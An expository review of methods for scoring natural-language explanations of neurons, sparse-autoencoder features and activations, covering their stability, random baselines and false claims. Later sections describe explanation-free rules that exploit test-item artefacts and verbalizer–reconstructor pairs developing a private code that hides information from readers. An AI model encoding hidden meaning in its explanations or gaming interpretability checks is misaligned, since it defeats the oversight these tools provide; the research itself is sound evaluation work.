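Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, treats the reproducibility of a paper's stated results as necessary but not sufficient for validity. This distinction is especially important for mechanistic research because its results are often easy to reproduce.

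Replicating a psychology experiment means recruiting new participants, but an interpretability experiment such as disabling three heads in GPT-2 small takes minutes. Researchers could therefore test a reviewer by asking for a prediction of an experiment's result on an unfamiliar network and then running the experiment. A few hundred such predictions would measure the reviewer's accuracy to within about five percentage points. When an experiment is that quick, though, there is little reason to rely on a prediction of its result. Predictions would be most useful for deciding which of a large network's millions of features to test, since nobody can test them all.

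## Scoring explanations of neurons and features by prediction

If an explanation correctly describes what a feature responds to, a model that reads the explanation (the scorer) should be able to predict where the feature is active in new text. Running the network shows where the feature is actually active, so this kind of review doesn't need a panel of experts or a later replication.

People could make the predictions too, but they are slow and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that it costs about $600 to have three people label each of 50,000 images for one explanation of one neuron, and up to $1 million to cover a few thousand neurons. Even a few labelling mistakes can distort the result when the concept is rare.

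### From activations to a score

The procedure has changed little since 2023. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) uses the following version.

1. Run the network on a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For each feature, select 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which it is active, and mark the active tokens.
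3. Show the marked snippets to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short explanation.
4. Give the explanation to a scorer, along with other snippets but without their activations. The scorer predicts where the feature is active.
5. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

One of their features was active in snippets such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "forced to retreat". The explainer described it as responding to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A scorer given that description should predict activity in "We needed to go back to" and none in a snippet about a baritone.

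### Simulation

The original scoring method, *simulation*, comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The scorer predicts a number for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations:

*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*p*ᵢ − *p̄*)²]

Here *a*ᵢ is the true activation at token *i*, *p*ᵢ is the predicted one, and *ā* and *p̄* are their averages. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so the scorer can predict values from 0 to 10 even if the true activations run into the thousands.

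Suppose a feature's explanation is "names of cities and, more weakly, words about travel", and the test text is "She left Paris for Rome".

| | She | left | Paris | for | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

Both rows average 2.8. The products of the paired deviations from this average add up to 48.8, and the squared deviations add up to 60.8 for the true activations and 44.8 for the predictions. The score is therefore 48.8 / √(60.8 × 44.8), or about 0.94.

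The explanation "names of national capitals and, more weakly, words about travel" would lead to the same predictions on this text and get the same score of 0.94. Only a sentence such as "She left Milan for Lyon" could distinguish the two explanations. An explanation about capital letters in the middle of a sentence might score even higher, since predictions of 0, 0, 7, 0 and 7 would get 0.98. A longer text would rule out many competing explanations, but only those that make different predictions somewhere in it.

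Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, and to score the explanations. They ran 50,000 texts through the network and explained each neuron from the 20 texts that activated it most, according to Atkinson and Feucht's *Automated Interpretability* (2024). According to OpenAI's summary of the work, just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of explanations scored poorly.

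An explanation can score poorly because it is wrong, because the scorer is weak, or because the neuron responds to so many unrelated things that no short explanation fits. Bills and colleagues found evidence for the third cause when they searched one layer for directions that were easier to explain than its neurons. The directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons, although the search had adjusted each direction to raise this score. SAEs later became the usual way to find such directions.

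Even a high simulation score also shows only that an explanation predicts a neuron's activity. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences. Both explanations predict the same activity, so the score can't distinguish them. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even GPT-4's most confident explanations had little or no causal support.

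### Detection and fuzzing

An SAE feature is typically active in fewer than one in 10,000 snippets, so the scorer mostly has to predict whether it is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore replaced the numerical predictions with yes-or-no questions. In *detection*, the scorer reads each snippet and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In *fuzzing*, the scorer reads each snippet with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature is active on the marked tokens. For a feature that responds to cities, the correct answer would be yes if "Paris" and "Rome" were marked and no if "She" and "for" were marked.

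Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on the word "to", but only in phrases about going back, such as "return to". The explanation "the word 'to'" would do well on fuzzing because it picks out the right token, but badly on detection because "to" also appears in many snippets where the feature is inactive.

Detection and fuzzing are also much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. Simulation costs $3,600 if the scorer can process a whole text at once, and $18,700 if it must work token by token. EleutherAI, Paulo's research group, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

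At these prices, researchers could score whole SAEs and compare them. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They measured interpretability with a form of detection, in which a language model describes a feature and then uses the description to predict which snippets activate the feature. The score is the model's accuracy. They note that such scores often fail to distinguish between SAE designs.

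### Choosing the test text

The choice of snippets affects both the explanation and its score. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on a feature's strongest activations were concise and specific but missed many weaker ones. Explanations based on activations of all strengths covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be meaningful. Testing an explanation only on the strongest activations would not reveal that it misses weaker ones.

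Testing on random text has the opposite drawback. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds to mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, and is active on about one token in 10,000. A sample of twenty random 32-token snippets would contain no active token about 94% of the time. A scorer could then be right every time by always predicting no activity, regardless of the explanation.

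Researchers avoid this by adding snippets in which the feature is known to be active, often half of the test. But an explanation can score well on such a test and still be far too broad, producing many false alarms on ordinary text. Suppose a scorer using the explanation is right about 90% of active snippets and 90% of inactive ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.9. If the feature is active in one of every 10,000 snippets of ordinary text, the scorer will wrongly flag about 1,100 snippets for each one it flags correctly.

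### Agreement with people

Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a scale from 1 to 4, how well 81 explanations fitted 700 text snippets. The Spearman (rank-order) correlation between these ratings and the automated scores was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. It was only 0.34 and 0.32 for two methods that need even less compute.

The first three figures are well above 0.35, the best that LLM judges reached when they rated scientific hypotheses. One likely reason is that the people and the scorers were judging much the same thing, how well a description fits particular pieces of text. The agreement is evidence that the scores capture this fit. Neither the people nor the scorers could see what the feature does in the network, so their agreement is not evidence about that.

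In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) measure how interpretable a feature is without using an explanation of it. They show a person or a language model five snippets, four in which the feature is active and one in which it is not, and ask for the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose served as the human judges and were right 64% of the time across 105 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy on a feature had a correlation of 0.77 with its fuzzing score, but only 0.48 with its detection score.

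This task measures whether a feature follows a recognisable pattern, which can help interpret a low prediction score. The explanation or the scorer is probably at fault if people can easily find the odd one out. If they can't, there may be no simple pattern to explain, though the feature may still be easier to understand from its effects. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description.

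### Ratings without predictions

Some researchers skip the predictions and ask a language model for a rating. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) propose a new SAE design. They had GPT-4o rate 100 features from each of several designs on a scale from 1 to 5, based on the consistency of the text that activated each feature. Their own design averaged 4.44, and three others averaged 4.25, 4.16 and 4.15.

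Errors in a rating like this are harder to notice, because a scorer that finds a pattern where there is none will predict badly on new text and get a lower score, while a judge that makes the same mistake will just give a high rating. Zeng and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's reliability, but the average ratings are so high that they leave little room to tell designs apart. If ratings varied by about one point from feature to feature, the margin of error on the difference between two designs would be 0.28 points, more than the gap between the top two. The new design led at every setting they tried, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but a judge consistently biased toward something irrelevant in the new design's features would produce the same lead.

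### Whether the scores repeat

Prediction scores can show which features or SAEs are easier to explain only if they stay about the same when someone repeats the test. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They scored explanations by simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. For purity, the scorer marks which texts clearly express the concept named in the explanation, and the score is high if those texts activate the feature most strongly.

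They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment and varied one part of the procedure at a time:

- the source of the text, which was the Pile, C4 (both mostly general web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw, meaning which ten texts they picked at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, with five draws in all
- the explainer, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
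- the wording, using the original explanation and three paraphrases

The scorer was always Gemini Flash. For each variation they calculated the ICC, with features as the items scored. They count an ICC of at least 0.75 as good and one below 0.5 as poor. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
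| Source of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording an explanation barely changed its simulation or detection score. This favours both methods, because it suggests that the scorer responds to what an explanation means. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have made it unusually easy for it to recognise them as equivalent. But when GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases for Pythia, the ICCs were still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

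Redrawing the texts had the opposite effect. The ICC for simulation and purity was about zero, so a feature's score on one draw was almost no help in predicting its score on the next. (ICC estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is close to it.) One Pythia feature received almost the same explanation on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18, while its detection score was 0.65 every time. Since the explanation hardly changed, the instability must have come from the test texts.

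The effect of changing the source of the text is harder to interpret. A feature that is easy to predict in code and hard to predict in Wikipedia may be a feature for code. However, van der Ben and colleagues found that the highest-scoring features also changed between the Pile and C4, which are too similar for differences in content to explain the change convincingly.

### How much of the instability is specific to this study

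Some details suggest that simulation could be somewhat more stable than this. Van der Ben and colleagues describe it as predicting a number for every token, but their printed instructions call for one number per text. If the scores came from those instructions, each correlation would be calculated from only a few numbers and would vary a lot by chance. The draws also came only from a feature's strongest activations. Restricting the range this way lowers a correlation, as it does for review scores among accepted papers.

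The average scores also vary too much between draws. Over the five draws, simulation scores averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 for Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 for Apertus. Each average covers well over 100 features, so averages from independent random draws should differ by only a few hundredths. The same draws were also high or low for both networks, which are unrelated. Something must therefore have affected all the features in a draw together, perhaps a random seed that selected the same positions from every feature's list of 100 texts.

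The ICC that the researchers used for draws counts a shift of this kind as disagreement, but the shift doesn't explain the low ICC for simulation. Removing it would raise that ICC only to about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations.

The finding that fuzzing is unreliable under every variation is less likely to generalise. Its average scores in this study were between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance, so the scorer could hardly do the task. When every feature scores close to chance, there is little real difference between features, which keeps the ICC low. The highest ICC for fuzzing here was 0.35, and a score with that ICC could correlate with another measure at no more than √0.35, or 0.59, except by luck. Yet Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.77 with human performance, so their fuzzing scores,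 which used 100 prompts per feature, must have been considerably more reliable.

Detection was the most stable method overall, but it had the weaker link to human performance in Paulo and Belrose's study. A researcher who considered only stability could therefore choose the method that is worse at measuring whether people can understand a feature.

### Differences between SAE designs

Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three SAE designs with everything else held fixed, then estimated how much each choice contributed to the total variation. The SAE design accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of method and model. It accounted for 15% in the eighth, detection on Apertus, where the source of the text accounted for 46%. For simulation and purity, the draw contributed the most on both models, at 47% to 63%.

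These shares are approximate because the experiments did not cover every combination of choices. The share for SAE design may be small because the scores are too noisy to show real differences, or because the three designs are about equally easy to explain, in which case even a perfect score would show little difference between them. Either way, if one paper reports a slightly higher average than another and the two used different texts, the texts are more likely than the SAEs to explain the difference.

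The comparison also depended on the scoring method. On Pythia, the standard design beat the newer Matryoshka design by 0.44 standard deviations on simulation, a small to medium effect, but the two designs scored about the same on fuzzing.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

An average score can stay the same while the individual scores change. Suppose three features score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on one draw, and 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 on the next. The average is 0.6 both times, but the feature that scored highest on the first draw scores lowest on the second. With hundreds of features, random errors in the individual scores largely cancel out, so the average can be steady even when no individual score is reliable.

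Detection's average for Apertus was 0.60 on all five draws, but the ICC was only 0.07. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring features from each pair of draws and found no more overlap than random selection would give, which is less than one shared feature on average. After rewording, however, about nine of the ten stayed the same.

This doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how well an explainer does on a whole SAE, because they need only the average score. But researchers often use the scores to choose individual features, for example to inspect by hand or to include in a circuit. A high score on a single draw of twenty texts, ten active and ten inactive, is then weak grounds for trusting the explanation. Comparing explanations from different draws wouldn't reveal the problem, because the explanations are usually very similar even when their scores differ.

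More test text should help. If the errors on different draws are independent, averaging *m* draws raises an ICC of *ρ* to

*ρ*ₘ = *mρ* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

For detection, reaching 0.75 would take about 14 draws on Pythia and 40 on Apertus. This is practical because detection takes little compute, and some researchers already use more text than a single draw contains. For example, Paulo and colleagues compared ways of writing explanations using 100 active and 100 inactive snippets per feature, ten times as many as in one of these draws. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring on several draws before drawing conclusions, and treating the scores with caution if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the overlap between top features is less than twice what chance would produce. Extra draws would add little for simulation as they ran it, because its ICC was about zero, so the test itself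 would have to change.

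## Whether a false explanation can earn a high score

Averaging over more test text makes a score more stable, but a false explanation can also have a stable, high score. One test is to remove something a good score should depend on and see whether the score drops. Researchers have done this with the explanation itself, the network's training, and the truth of the explanation's claims. In each case, some scores stayed surprisingly high.

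### Answering without reading the explanation

In fuzzing, the scorer decides whether a feature is active on a snippet's marked tokens. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how well a program could do this without seeing the explanation or the snippet's words. Such an *explanation-free rule* relies only on how the test items were built, such as which positions are marked.

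Chen used fuzzing results from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their explanations. The main sample covered 500 random features from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, with 1,001 stored runs by LLM scorers. The scorers' balanced accuracy was 0.838, while a rule that only counted the marks in each snippet reached 0.969.

The rule works because the website's software marks active and inactive snippets differently. In a snippet where the feature is active, the software marks every token with at least 30% of the snippet's highest activation. An inactive snippet has no such tokens, so the software marks some arbitrarily. It marks as many as the average number of active tokens in the active snippets, rounded up. That average includes tokens too weakly active to be marked.

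Suppose a feature's activations on "She left Paris for good" are 0, 1, 8, 1 and 0. Three tokens are active, but only "Paris" reaches 30% of the maximum, so the snippet gets one mark. If the other active snippets are similar, every inactive snippet gets three. Answering "no" for snippets with three marks and "yes" for the rest will then be right every time. In Chen's sample, active snippets had 1.9 marks on average and inactive ones had 3.6.

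This rule has one advantage over the LLM scorers because Chen supplied it with the number of marks in the inactive snippets. A version without that information, which treated the snippets with the most marks as inactive, scored 0.905. Chen thought of this version after seeing the data, then tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the LLM scorers scored 0.844. On 27 runs for another model, Gemma 2, the difference was too uncertain to show which scored higher.

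Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them with a version of the site's software. The items in the rebuilt runs were in the same order as in the stored runs, which is good evidence that the rebuilt marks are also right.

Simulation, in which the scorer predicts an activation for every token, also contains clues that don't depend on the explanation. Neuronpedia cuts its 17-token snippets around the strongest activation, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of active snippets. Predicting 1 for the ninth token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.732.

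OpenAI's test sets for the neurons of GPT-2 XL mix texts that activate a neuron strongly with random texts. On 400 of these neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. Predicting each text's average activation for every word in it would score 0.288. An explanation could therefore earn a competitive score by identifying the right kind of text, even if it were wrong about what in the text activates the neuron.

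Detection is safe from mark-counting because it shows the scorer no marks.

### Whether real scorers use the giveaways

A rule that ignores the explanation can beat the LLM scorers even if the scorers read the explanation carefully. To test whether the scorers had been counting marks, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that active and inactive snippets had the same patterns of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, had evidently not been counting, because its score changed by only 0.001.

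The other scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is no longer available to rerun. In the stored results, it accepted active snippets 24 percentage points less often when the middle token had no mark. It may have relied on position, but snippets that peak away from the middle could also be harder to judge.

A more direct test is to shuffle the explanations among the features. If the scores stay the same, the scorer isn't using the explanations. Chen tried this on 49 features with 64-token passages of ordinary web text, cut so that the peak activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real explanations and 0.013 when given the shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019. A simulation score can therefore depend heavily on the explanation, provided the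 test items don't reveal the answer.

A shuffled explanation is easy to beat because it usually describes something unrelated. "Names of cities" is too broad an explanation for a feature that represents national capitals, but it would still score far higher than "legal terms". A control that used the explanation of a similar feature would be harder to beat and more informative.

Chen did not find that the giveaways had distorted published rankings. Jev's scores for the 49 features on Neuronpedia's snippets had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on ordinary text, and a preregistered test did not show that the position of the peak had reordered the features. This is weak reassurance, because the test failed to detect such a distortion in all 200 trials when Chen planted one in half of a set of features.

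There is somewhat better evidence about one published comparison, in which an SAE with 131,000 features beat one with 16,000 by 0.03 on fuzzing. When Chen removed the differences in marking and had Llama 3.1 70B rescore both SAEs, the gap changed by only 0.004.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Even if a scorer predicts well from an explanation, the feature may have little to do with anything the network learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, which have learned nothing about language. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in another they used the model before training.

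They also needed a case in which explanations should fail, so they kept the trained network but fed it random numbers in place of words, with new numbers each time a word appeared. Llama 3.1 70B then explained 100 features from each SAE and scored the explanations, mainly by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the scores for random input were near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively poorly.

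A random network can produce features that are easy to explain because it still turns each word into a consistent list of numbers, and an SAE can pick out a single word from these. One feature of an untrained network was active on "papers", and its explanation was about that word. The explanation correctly predicts when the feature is active, but its high score doesn't show that the network had learned something about papers.

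Some of the other explanations were themselves misleading. In its strongest examples, one feature was active only on "Stark", as in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as responding to nouns for people or entities that possess or have authority over something. A reader who saw only this explanation would think the random network had an abstract concept of ownership.

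The most common reply to the study is that single-word features explain the result. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* makes this argument, noting that such features are the easiest to explain. The same contributor cites a 2023 experiment by the AI company Anthropic on a one-layer network with random weights. Many of the network's features were also active on single words, and the researchers could not make much sense of the rest.

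Heap and colleagues' own data support the reply. They measured how widely each feature's activation spread across different tokens, using entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on four words has an entropy of 2. In trained networks the entropy rose in later layers, while in random ones it tended to stay low. Only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and high scores. A researcher could therefore tell the networks apart by looking at entropy and scores together, but not from the average score alone. So Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing of interest in trained networks.

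The result also depends on how researchers look for features. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method without SAEs, and its scores were 0.60 to 0.68 for random versions of three language models and 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found high detection scores for SAE features of a random GPT-2, but these features changed each time the researchers trained a new SAE, so retraining would have exposed them.

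Random baselines can test a scoring method as well as an SAE. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, scores based on matching features to human-labelled concepts were much lower for an untrained SAE than for trained ones. Another measure gave the untrained SAE a higher score than the trained ones, which is a good reason not to use it.

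### Random feature directions

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which stores the direction each feature stands for. GPT-4o-mini explained 200 features from each SAE and scored each explanation by detection on 100 texts, half of which activated the feature.

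In one version of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting points throughout training. Explanations for this version scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE of the same design. From these scores alone, almost random directions seem about as easy to explain as learned ones.

However, training could still change these "close" directions a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues required each direction to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction can meet this requirement and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to its starting point. By comparison, two random directions in this network, Gemma 2 2B, would typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

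The encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when each feature is active, which is all the explanation has to predict. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The average for that version can't have been more than 0.79, even if every feature above 0.7 had a perfect score. The paper's headline comparison of 0.87 for its baselines and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs therefore doesn't describe all the baselines. Scores barely change when the directions are badly constrained, which is still troubling because researchers often treat the direction as the thing they have explained.

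The paper's other experiment is easier to interpret. The researchers generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained SAEs of four designs to rebuild them. The SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Yet three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can evidently rebuild activations well even when most of its features are wrong. Korznikov and colleagues see their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a reason to abandon them.

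### Rebuilding an activation from text

A newer method uses reconstruction to train the explanations themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of models developed at Anthropic that together form a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA). The *verbalizer* turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the *reconstructor* tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Both begin as copies of the network under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation.

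During training, the verbalizer writes a description of each activation *h*, and the reconstructor produces an estimate *ĥ* from it. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer *ĥ* is to *h*, while the reconstructor learns to bring them closer still. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − mean(‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / mean(‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two activations, and *h̄* is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives a mean squared distance of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

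The FVE doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If a verbalizer wrote "Rome" whenever the network was reading about Paris, and "Paris" whenever it was reading about Rome, the reconstructor would learn the swap and the FVE would be just as high. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point by distinguishing between identifying an activation and describing it. The reconstructor only needs enough information to identify the right activation.

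NLA explanations make sense to human readers mainly because of how training starts. Claude, Anthropic's language model, summarises a large number of text snippets, and the verbalizer and reconstructor are first trained on these summaries. A penalty later discourages the verbalizer from straying too far from what it learned. But Claude is given only the text, not the activations, so its summaries are at best good guesses about what the network represents.

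### False claims in NLA explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text the network was reading. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a source that the passage never mentioned. For the NLA of Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as the FVE rose.

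The reconstructor is not much help in finding false claims. Deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to look for themes and repeated claims, then confirm them with other methods.

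This approach has produced discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Many details in the explanations could have been wrong without affecting the outcome, because the researchers needed only a good lead.

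All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which a judge can check. No comparable rate exists for the more interesting claims about how the network interprets the text, such as whether it represents the text as a likely test. There is little reason to assume that these claims are more accurate.

### Starting from false statements

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment on whether training for reconstruction can correct a bad start. The experimenters trained two NLAs for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries that Claude was told to make false. Another version of Claude then judged what share of each NLA's claims was plausible, which here meant true of the input text.

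| | Ordinary start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before training for reconstruction | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE afterwards | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims afterwards | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start reached almost the same FVE as the ordinary NLA, although the judge found 99.3% of its claims implausible. The ordinary NLA was also unreliable, with 92.4% of its claims judged implausible, and it became less accurate as its FVE rose. The two differed by only 0.02 in FVE, but the share of claims not judged implausible was about eleven times higher for the ordinary NLA.

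Even when told to invent everything, Claude nearly always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, so its false summaries contained some true information. That small amount may account for most of the score. In a side experiment, an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's summaries, which is about that word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The model was also small, and the experimenters used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had for the same model. The percentages don't directly measure faithfulness, because the judge compared claims with the text and not with the network's computation.

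Lek and colleagues found similar problems in larger models when they tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported or contradicted by the input text. Yet a language model that read only the explanation could pick the text's true continuation from ten options 97–99% of the time. The explanations therefore contain a lot of information about the activations, but readers can't rely on most of the individual claims.

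In the same study, Lek and colleagues addressed the weakness of shuffled explanations by replacing an explanation with one for a closely related text that had a different answer. For example, Alice lends a book to Bob in one text, and Bob lends it to Alice in the other. An explanation that mentions only the loan would gain nothing on this test. Early in training, the right explanation typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong explanation did. A few hundred updates later, it made the correct answer three to eleven times as probable.

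Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between the FVE and a combined index of these faults ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 across the models. Anthropic had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, so the increase may depend on the model or how the NLA was trained. Neither result suggests that a higher FVE makes the claims more accurate.

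### Changing one claim at a time

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested how much the reconstruction depends on individual claims. Dingeto took explanations from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one, and rebuilt the activation. Only about 2% of 1,517 changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse, though the true share is probably higher because the test is not very sensitive. Masking the content words ruined the reconstruction but paraphrasing did not, which suggests that the score mostly reflects the gist of the text.

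More worryingly, the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code, as in the example of the swapped cities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the information is probably not hidden in the choice of words or their order. But these tests would miss the swapped cities, because a French translation would still name the wrong city.

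Dingeto found codes of this kind in a small artificial setting with known facts. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false statements. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that had never seen the verbalizer's output, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction dropped from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements still affected it. This test could also work on large NLAs and would show whether their explanations mean the same thing to an outside reader.

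### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues tried to fix a flaw in the reward. An ordinary reconstructor must give a single estimate, which is in effect the average of all the activations that fit the explanation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that narrows it down to east or west is informative, but the average of east and west is the same as the average of all four, so the verbalizer gets no reward for it.

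An alternative method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor uses the explanation to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points north-east, an explanation that narrows the original direction to east or west rules out north and earns a reward. Across three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims. The method still rewards whatever helps predict the activation, so false but useful wording can survive.

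Dingeto's RECAP changes the network under study. During training, extra components predict chosen facts from the network's activations, which pushes the network to keep those facts in an easily readable form. A researcher can then check an NLA's claims with a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the activation directly. On Pythia-160M, the probe distinguished true from false claims about the chosen facts with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

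Dingeto also edited explanations to be false while keeping their reconstruction scores as high as possible. The probe still detected the false claims, with an AUC of 0.95, whereas a probe on the ordinary network did no better than chance. However, RECAP covers only facts chosen in advance and requires further training of the network. It is also better at detecting false claims than at preventing them. A new NLA for the modified Pythia model stated the chosen content correctly only 44–46% of the time.

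### What to report beside a score

Chen recommends reporting every explanation score alongside the score of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. If the rule does as well as the scorer, the score alone is not evidence for the explanation. Chen also advises cutting test passages at random positions and marking inactive snippets the same way as active ones, so that such rules have fewer cues to use.

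At minimum, a report should also include the score for a shuffled explanation as a control, though the explanation of a similar feature would be a better control. To support a claim that the network has learned something, the report also needs scores for a version with random weights, preferably with a measure of how many features respond to a single word. The report should also show how much scores vary between samples of test text, since van der Ben and colleagues found that this variation can be large enough to hide the differences between features.

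For an NLA, the FVE needs at least two other measures alongside it: the share of claims that the input text supports, and the FVE obtained with an independently trained reconstructor. Neither of these added measures can confirm a claim about the network's own reasoning.

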